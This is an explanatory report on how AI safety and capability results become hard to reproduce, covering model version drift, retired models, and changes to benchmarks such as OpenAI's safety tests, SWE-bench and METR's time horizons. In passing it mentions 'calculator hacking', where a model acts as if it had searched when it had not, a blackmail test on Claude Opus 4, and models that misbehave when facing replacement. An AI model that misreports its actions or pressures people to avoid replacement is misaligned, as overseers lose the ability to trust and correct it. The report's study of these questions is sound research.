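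One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author didn't rescore the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The paper also gives the number of companies that document behaviour changes as both four and three, and it treats `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias in one place but says elsewhere that Anthropic's names of that generation are fixed.

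The average of 44.4% is therefore rough and would change with a different choice of questions. The zeros are more reliable because a single counterexample would refute each of them, and Abraham and Bucknall searched current and archived documents for one.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a separate audit of seven developers and six hosting companies. Its standard is somewhat different, requiring a provider to identify the version it evaluated, show the served version in its API, and explain which changes lead to new tests or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers met all three conditions in its public documents. The two samples probably overlap, so the agreement between the audits is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 separate providers would be.

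The ICML paper also includes four small experiments on live systems. Behaviour varied between services offering DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated requests with randomness turned down. Some models also steered users away from a harmful topic without refusing, which would not show up in a count of refusals. Because no provider links its service to a specific evaluated version, the researchers could not trace these differences to a cause.

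Contracts might discourage people from running such checks. Abraham and Bucknall interpret the terms of six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention it directly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. But the clauses have hardly stopped academic testing. Researchers have used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in more than 20,000 published papers on language processing alone. The clauses are a more serious risk for a company that wants to test a rival's models.

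### How much does behaviour change?

The ChatGPT drift paper compared two snapshots three months apart. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tested four GPT models at intervals over 18 months. Each time, they gave the models the same chemical formulas and asked for each compound's band gap, an energy (in electronvolts, eV) that helps determine how well a material conducts electricity. They scored the answers by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

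| Model | Average error (eV) | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

The 43% jump for GPT-4o is about 0.8 eV, too large for a scientist to ignore. Venugopal and colleagues trace it to a single change at OpenAI on November 20, 2024, which they call undocumented. But OpenAI has a GPT-4o snapshot with that date in its name. The team's requests most likely began going to that snapshot. If so, requesting the older one by name would have avoided the problem.

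The smaller deviations are harder to interpret. Venugopal and colleagues put each question to a model ten times and took the most common answer, but some randomness would remain. They did not track an open-weight model on the same schedule, which would have shown how much the error varies when the model stays the same.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, suggests that a change of model often matters less than one might expect. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model. To check their forecasts, they measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from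 August 2025 to March 2026.

The size of a change is the larger rate divided by the smaller, so a rise from 2 to 4 cases per 100,000 and a fall from 4 to 2 are both changes by a factor of two. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between models, so the largest changes came with new models.

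The variation doesn't show that the models themselves were drifting, because it could have other causes. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, and Williams and colleagues warn that this confounds the comparison. Users may also have asked for different things, for example when a school term began. Some of the variation could also be chance. The sample was roughly 40,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would appear about twice a week on average, but might not appear at all one week and appear five times the next.

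These explanations have different consequences for a published safety score. If users changed their requests, a benchmark with fixed questions would still give the same result, but it would predict real-world harm less well. If OpenAI changed the system prompt, the old score might no longer describe the product. Only OpenAI has the logs needed to tell the two explanations apart.

The same study looked at "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live service. They suspect the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed. If they are right, the same weights produced this behaviour many times more often in one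 set-up than in the other.

Reports of a misbehaviour rate from live use should therefore give dates as well as the model name. The name still matters a good deal for safety, because the largest changes are the most likely to cause harm, and in this study those coincided with new models.

### How many published results depend on retired models?

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers published from 2018 to 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They had an open-weight model, Gemma 4, list every model each paper's authors had run. In a manual check of 100 papers, 94.6% of the models Gemma 4 listed were correct. They then looked up the retirement dates of the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

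Of the papers, 20,575 used at least one of these closed models. On June 24, 2026:

- 14,723 (71.6%) relied on at least one deprecated version, meaning that its provider had announced its retirement or already shut it down.
- 7,067 (34.3%) relied on at least one version that was already shut down.
- 1,348 (6.6%) had lost every one of these closed models that they used.

Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact snapshot.

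Dong and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. Nearly a third of the mentions could not be matched to a dated version, often because the paper gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT". A paper with no datable model is still included in the total but can't be counted as relying on a retired model. Among the 17,829 papers with at least one datable model, the shares rise to 83% for deprecated versions and 40% for shut-down ones. The analysis also leaves out closed models from other companies.

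However, some of the team's choices push the figures up, so the 71.6% may not be a strict lower bound. When a paper names only a family such as "GPT-4o", the team assigns it the family's retirement dates, reasoning that companies usually retire a whole line at once. But OpenAI announced the end of the first GPT-4o snapshot in April 2026 and of the other two only in October, so some of these papers may have used a version that was still active in June. The team's table also lists Gemini 2.5's release date as its deprecation date, so those models would count as deprecated from their first day.

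The figure for deprecated models is less worrying, since researchers can still call a deprecated model until its shutdown date. The 34.3% is a better measure of how much work nobody can repeat, though many of those papers also used models that remain available.

The situation has worsened since June. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the two most used closed models in the collection, each appearing in about 6,500 papers. OpenAI scheduled the last GPT-4 snapshot and the first GPT-4o snapshot for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots for January 14, 2027.

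Dong and colleagues did not count safety papers separately, and they left out preprints and web posts, where much safety research appears. But several of the safety results discussed earlier depend on models in the same retirement lists. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4, the model used in the blackmail test, on June 15, 2026.

The emergent misalignment work used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will shut down together with their base models. Since May 7, 2026, OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it, so a new group already can't repeat the work on those models. The general finding will be easier to check than the exact rates, because the open-weight models that Turner and colleagues used remain available.

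### What do providers promise about retired models?

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. It announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on October 14, three months ahead, although neither looks like a specialised variant. It gives no reason next to the dates.

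Shutdown dates can also change. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026 scheduled the speech model `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20` for shutdown on July 23, but the company's current list gives January 6, 2027.

Going by the dates that Dong and colleagues collected, Anthropic gave about two months' notice before withdrawing several recent models, including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. That is enough time to re-run a benchmark, but not much for an outside group to notice a suspicious result, obtain funding and design a careful replication.

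A model can also disappear from one service and remain on another. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, but kept it in the API. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. That gave researchers 143 more days with the model, though a different host may use different filters or compression. Governments can also cut off access, as the United States temporarily did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

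Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025) contains the strongest promise about old models. For at least as long as it exists, the company will keep the weights of every model it has released publicly and every model it uses heavily in-house from then on. When it retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcript with Anthropic's analysis. The company's reasons for these commitments include the limits that retirement places on research, the possible welfare of the models, and the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave.

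In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Stored weights make it possible to restore a model and settle a dispute years later. But only Anthropic can decide to restore one, and the commitment doesn't cover the filters and system prompts that surrounded the model, which a researcher would also need to repeat a test of the whole product.

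Anthropic says it can't keep every model running because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Its one exception so far is Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model was retired on January 5, 2026, but remains available to all paying users on claude.ai and to API users who request access, which Anthropic says it will grant liberally. Dong and colleagues list Opus 3 as retired, so some of the experiments they count as lost can probably still be repeated. Anthropic has not promised the same access to other models.

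OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. This would probably suit a business better than a university group that wants to repeat one experiment. For research, it might be cheaper to bring an old model back for a few weeks when someone has a specific result to check, but none of these policies includes a right to ask for that.

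### What open weights solve

Once researchers have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't change or withdraw their copy. Dong and colleagues relied on this in their study. They recorded the exact revision of Gemma 4, its numerical precision and the versions of the software that ran it, so other groups with the hardware can repeat the extraction. The original work took about 90 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

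Authors still have to record exactly which open-weight model they used, including its size. In the papers Dong and colleagues examined, 19% of the mentions of open-weight models didn't include a size, and models with the same family name can range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Using an open model through a hosting company also creates some uncertainty about what was tested. For example, Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, but Groq doesn't state what precision it uses for the same weights.

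Hardware limits which models people study. Among the papers' open-weight models of known size, the median had 8 billion parameters, and a few institutions did much of the work on models above 70 billion. An experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model may be perfectly repeatable but still a poor guide to a much larger commercial system.

Developers of open-weight models often keep the training data secret. Other researchers can then confirm that a model deceives users in a certain test, but they can't search the data for the examples that taught it to do so. Companies that build products on open-weight models can also fine-tune them, replace the system prompt or remove safeguards, so safety test results for the original model don't automatically apply to those products.

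An open-weight model is usually the better choice for testing claims about how a certain kind of training affects models in general, because other groups can repeat the work years later. A claim about ChatGPT or Claude still requires a test of that product. Researchers can at least save every request and response while the model is available, so that others can re-grade the answers later.

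## Why do scores on the same benchmark stop being comparable?

Readers use benchmark scores to compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. That only works if the test stays the same, and the people who maintain benchmarks often change them without changing the name. They do it in five main ways:

- They correct or remove faulty questions.
- They replace a saturated test, on which most models already score close to the maximum, with a harder one.
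- They change the harness, for example by giving models better tools or more room to work.
- They change the grader or the scoring rule.
- They change the reference, meaning the figure against which they judge a score, such as an earlier model's result.

Most of these changes improve the test, but they can also change which model comes out ahead. As an invented example, take a test of 100 questions, 10 of which have a wrong answer in the key:

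| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct on the 90 sound questions | 62 | 65 |
| Marked correct on the 10 faulty questions | 8 | 1 |
| Score with all 100 questions | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Score after removing the faulty ones | 68.9% | 72.2% |

Model A leads Model B by 4 points before the questions with wrong answers in the key are removed, and trails by more than 3 afterwards. Model A may have matched the wrong answers because the key was in its training data, or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions. Model B may have lost points on those questions by answering them correctly.

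Comparing old scores with new ones can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a third model scores 69.5% on the 90 sound questions. It looks slightly worse than Model A, whose published score is 70%, even though it did better than A on those 90 questions.

### OpenAI's tests for harmful content

OpenAI's system cards report how often a model avoids producing content that the company's policies forbid. Earlier cards relied on a set of tests called Standard evaluations. By November 2025, scores on these tests had become "relatively saturated", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which reports results on harder Production Benchmarks instead.

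OpenAI based the new tests on difficult conversations from real use that its existing models did not yet handle well. This selection partly explains the low scores, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Someone who compares a Standard score in one card with a Production score in a later one could mistake the change of test for a decline in safety.

Choosing test cases because older models failed them also puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models are equally safe, but each mishandles a different 10% of requests. On a test made only from the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%. In practice the effect is much smaller, because a request that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. The effect doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.1 much, since OpenAI describes its results as comparable to those of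 its predecessors.

In the same card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of GPT-5 Instant, dated August 15 and October 3. The new model scored better than the August version in every category, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. If the card had listed only "GPT-5 Instant", readers would have seen either an improvement in every category or a decline in four, depending on which version OpenAI had tested.

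In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), the columns for earlier models have no such dates. The card includes only OpenAI's usual warning that the figures come from the models' latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. Comparing against the latest version makes sense when deciding whether to replace the model now in service, but it makes progress over time harder to follow. Suppose a model scores 0.85 at launch, updates raise its score to 0.90, and its successor scores 0.91. The successor's card would show a gain of 0.01, although the launch scores differ by 0.06.

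OpenAI also changed some of the tests between cards. It merged the "harassment" category into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". The gore scores can therefore be compared with the old violence scores, but the new hate scores also cover harassment, so they aren't comparable with the old ones.

Both cards also have a section on jailbreaks, but the tests are quite different. In November, OpenAI added known jailbreaks to examples from its tests of forbidden content. In May, it used attackers that adapt and escalate over a whole conversation. The May results include a decline from GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI calls them "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the evaluation.

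Comparisons within one system card are more reliable, because OpenAI can give both models the same conversations. It then applies McNemar's test, which looks only at the conversations where one model gave a safe response and the other didn't. If the new model did worse on 12 of these and better on 3, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold.

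| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7% safe | 70.3% safe | Yes |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | Yes |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | No |
| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | No |

The hate score fell further than the sexual content score, but its drop wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because OpenAI has fewer conversations in the hate category. Two separate cards give only the percentages, so a reader comparing them can't test for significance.

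OpenAI also changed the scoring rule for HealthBench, the test of answers to health questions. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grader's criteria, so the company now adjusts for length. For a raw score s and an average answer length of L characters, the new score is:

s − 2.99 × (L − 2,000) / 500

This reverses the order of two models:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
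|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

The differences are small, and the adjustment is reasonable if the extra length adds nothing useful. OpenAI handled this change well by recomputing the earlier models' scores and printing both figures, so readers can see how the new rule changed them.

### An audit of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a finished model, for example because the law requires a company to erase someone's data. The resulting model is usually compared with one retrained from scratch without that data. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move per Checkpoint* (Shen and Li, 2026) reports an audit of 263 released checkpoints of image-recognition models, in which some of the published pass or fail verdicts depended on a choice that the releases don't record.

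These models use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using stored averages and variances. The model collects these statistics from the images it processes, separately from the weight updates. A model retrained without the removed data has statistics from the remaining data only. An unlearned model has the statistics left by its unlearning procedure, which may no longer suit its changed weights. Shen and Li left the weights unchanged, recomputed the statistics from the data the model was supposed to retain, and scored the model again.

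Their main results concern MU-Bench, a benchmark for unlearning. Its pass rule doesn't use a retrained model. It compares the model's accuracy on the removed data, d_f, with its accuracy on test data, d_t, and admits the model if:

|d_f − d_t| ≤ 0.05

A model's accuracy on the images it was meant to forget is compared with its own test accuracy, because a model that has forgotten images should recognise them about as well as images it has never seen. Recomputing the statistics can change both accuracies. For one model, the gap between them grew from 0.0414 to 0.0573, which turned a pass into a fail.

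Shen and Li could reproduce the published figures of 71 admitted models in the main group, and 8 of these failed after the recomputation. Of 42 excluded models whose figures they could reproduce, 4 passed. The total number of passes therefore fell only from 71 to 67, even though 12 verdicts changed.

Averages for a whole unlearning method can mislead in the same way. In one group of 45 models, average accuracy on the removed data barely changed, but accuracy for 8 of the models changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. A good result for the method therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for the checkpoint someone downloads.

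Shen and Li present their recomputation as a second defensible convention, not as a correction of the original verdicts. Many of the changes were also borderline. Of the 14 changes they examined further, 12 held up when they started from the originally published figures. Four were larger than the shifts that recomputing causes in models that have unlearned nothing, and only two met both conditions. Of another 45 models that they trained themselves, 20 shifted noticeably, but no verdict changed.

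The statistics were out of date, which seems to explain the shifts better than the removed data does. When Shen and Li put all the removed data back into the recomputation, accuracy on that data moved by an average of only 0.057 percentage points.

The audit is good evidence that a pass or fail result can depend on an unrecorded choice, but its rates apply only to this kind of image model. Most current unlearning research is on language models, which don't store such statistics.

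### The editions of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It measures capability, not safety, but its makers intended it partly to inform policy on AI risks. Scale AI's page for *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the first edition, which had 3,000 questions. The number of questions later fell to 2,700 and then to 2,500.

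Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the benchmark, describe its 2,500-question edition in *Humanity's Last Exam*, along with a public review held after release to correct questions. Nature published this edition in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Concerns about faulty questions continued, and a month later a team at Alibaba released its own revision, described in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

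The newest edition, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists HLE-Diamond in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as one of nine tests in its current Intelligence Index, which no longer includes the older HLE. A 60% score on HLE and a 60% score on HLE-Diamond come from different exams, even if an article calls both "Humanity's Last Exam".

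Scores on the same edition of a benchmark may not be comparable either. On HLE, Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 questions without images, so that it could compare models that can't process images. The 55.5% it lists for Claude Fable 5 is a score on this smaller set, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

The graders have also changed. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to decide whether an answer matched the key, while Artificial Analysis used GPT-4o. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgement. At the same time, it replaced the graders of two other tests and updated a third test. Most models' index scores changed by less than one point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. The index averages several tests, so scores on an individual test may have changed more.

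The early HLE scores were low partly by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They tried each proposed question on several leading models and generally rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam. A new model that wasn't used in the filtering might have scored a little higher without being any more capable, much as with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. But this can explain at most a small part of the rise to over 50%.

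### The SWE-bench family

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, and some bug reports were too vague to act on, so the benchmark could understate models' abilities.

The accuracy of SWE-bench scores mattered for safety because OpenAI used models' ability to do software engineering unaided when it rated the risk from their autonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) therefore presented a subset of 500 problems, chosen after three software experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699.

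In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, the company examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix that used another name would fail.

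OpenAI chose problems that models found hard, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems alone are 16% of the 500, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

The second reason is that the problems and their solutions are public, and models have learned some of them in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain tasks or their original fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, but the model had learned it from the project's release notes. Model A in the invented example could have gained its marks on the faulty questions in a similar way.

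OpenAI competes with the other developers on this benchmark, so it had a stake in the decision to drop it. But it found the same problem in its own model and published examples that others can check. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it found some leaked tasks there too.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Artificial Analysis includes no SWE-bench test in its current index and measures coding with FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

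Epoch AI's own results also show how much a harness can affect scores. On February 12, 2026, it made major changes to the software that runs the models, the computing environment and the limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI reran the most important models, and its default chart now leaves out all results from before the change. A chart that combined the old and new results would show a jump in AI progress in February that came from these changes.

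Testers also used different numbers of tasks, because some tasks didn't run reliably on their computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, and Epoch AI uses 484. This probably matters much less, since Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Frozen and revised tests

If maintainers never change a test, all its scores come from the same version, but known errors remain and the questions have more time to leak into training data. Revising the test fixes the errors, but new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. METR faced this choice with the tasks it uses to measure time horizons.

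When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, every earlier score became hard to compare with new ones. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version with 135 corrected problems and 12 fewer problems overall, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). With so many errors, revising the benchmark was still better than leaving it unchanged.

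Keeping questions private slows leaks. HLE holds back a private set, and a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned the public ones. For a similar reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight when it revised its index in September. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors, so they depend on the maintainer to do it.

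Version numbers let readers see that a test has changed. Epoch AI called its February harness upgrade v2.0.0 and used v2.0.1 to v2.0.3 for later changes that it didn't expect to affect scores. It also keeps the first version of FrontierMath available. But version numbers only help if people quote them along with the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A month later, version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, and added two new tests, so an Intelligence Index score of 63 is now ambiguous without the version number.

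Maintainers can also estimate how scores on two versions correspond by running several models on both. Suppose one model scores 60% on the old version and 52% on the new one, while another scores 70% and 65%. A third model that scored 65% on the old version, halfway between the first two, would probably score around 58.5% on the new one. This estimate fails if the third model had gained unusually many marks from the faulty questions, as Model A did. Running more models on both versions would show how much the change in score varies from model to model.

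If the testers saved the models' answers, they can often re-score them without running any model again:

| Change | Can testers re-score saved answers? |
|---|---|
| Removing questions | Yes |
| Correcting the answer key | Yes, if the question stays the same |
| Rewording a question | No, the models must answer it again |
| New grader or scoring rule | Yes |
| New harness | No |
| New, harder test | No |
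| New reference | Often, if results for the new reference exist |

Re-scoring is more exact than estimating from other models. To re-score models after removing faulty questions, testers don't need the full answers, only a record of which questions each model got right. An overall percentage isn't enough, because testers couldn't work out Model A's 68.9% on the sound questions from its overall 70% alone.

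## How did revisions change METR's estimates of AI time horizons?

METR publishes a chart of leading models' 50% time horizons, the same measure it used for the early Mythos Preview. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits this chart with helping to start campaigns for slower AI development. Between January and March 2026, METR changed the tasks, the harness and the statistics behind the chart.

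### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven were research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each. The other 66 were single steps that take 30 seconds or less, such as picking which of four files is a shell script.

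METR arrives at a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (the ordinary average would be 2.5). Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's figure. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks in the current set at 29%.
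2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a later note on its statistics, METR gives the curve as:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is natural. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

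For each model, METR looks for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It does this by maximising:

L = Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the model's success rate on a task, and w is the task's weight, 1/√n, where n is the number of similar tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

To get a 95% interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve. The intervals are wide. METR originally estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a METR note that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

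### New tasks and a new harness

In January 2026, METR replaced its original estimates, now called TH1, with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the suite to 228 tasks. The two suites have 102 identical tasks. The added tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the first paper. Most of the tasks METR changed or removed had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to game.

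The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models' time horizons. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

METR also moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

METR had to run models on the new tasks, and it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools, and some models had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend much. METR had tried the new tasks on an early GPT-4 snapshot and on o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew them, so it could include both, but those runs used the evaluation platform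 Vivaria.

METR's release lists these changes, with horizons in minutes:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

GPT-5's estimate rose between the two columns because of METR's revision, not because the model got better at software. METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. Most do, but the new estimate for GPT-4 1106, 3.6 minutes, is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

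METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the harness. It ran three models on both sets of tasks in both harnesses, which makes it possible to check. The horizons are again in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
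| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, switching the harness from Vivaria to Inspect made almost no difference. On the old tasks, the switch cut o3's horizon by 17% and GPT-4o's by 35%, and METR found that both models had scored significantly higher in Vivaria. The harness's share of the change therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's comparison of harnesses didn't include GPT-5, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-5's 76-minute rise came from the change in tasks.

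### What happened to the trend

METR summarises progress as a doubling time, the number of days in which the horizon of the leading models doubles. It reports these figures, with 95% intervals where it gives them:

| Models released | TH1 doubling time (days) | TH1.1 doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

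With a doubling time of D days, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(730/D) over two years, which is about 21 if D is 165 and about 48 if D is 131.

The difference looks smaller when expressed as a date. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, which is about five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes. Five doublings take about 27 months at TH1's slower rate and 21 at TH1.1's faster one, so switching from TH1 to TH1.1 moves the forecast for a one-month horizon roughly half a year earlier.

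The trend since 2019 changed little because METR had to reuse its TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The revision lowered the estimates for the GPT-4 models, in the middle of that trend, and raised those for the newest models, at the end, which bent the line but barely changed its overall slope. The trend since 2023 starts with the GPT-4 models, so lowering their estimates made it steeper.

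It is hard to tell from the intervals whether the change since 2023 is more than chance. They overlap between 129 and 161 days. METR points out that the new doubling time lies inside the old interval, but the old doubling time lies slightly outside the new one. METR also cautions that the intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. But 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some in altered form. Chance should therefore have moved the result less than the intervals suggest, so their overlap is only weak evidence that the underlying trend is the same.

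A better test would be to resample the shared tasks together, refit both trends each time and measure the spread of the difference between them. METR thinks the new suite probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measures a slightly different trend, but it considers the better tasks worth that change.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of the TH1.1 data suggests that the large percentage changes for GPT-4 may mean little. They let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with the time it takes humans, whereas METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in a model's success rate can therefore change its horizon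 a lot. GPT-4 1106's fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes happened within this range, and so did part of the apparent acceleration since 2023.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. Another outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports the doubling times more directly. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks no human had completed, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and counting the failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

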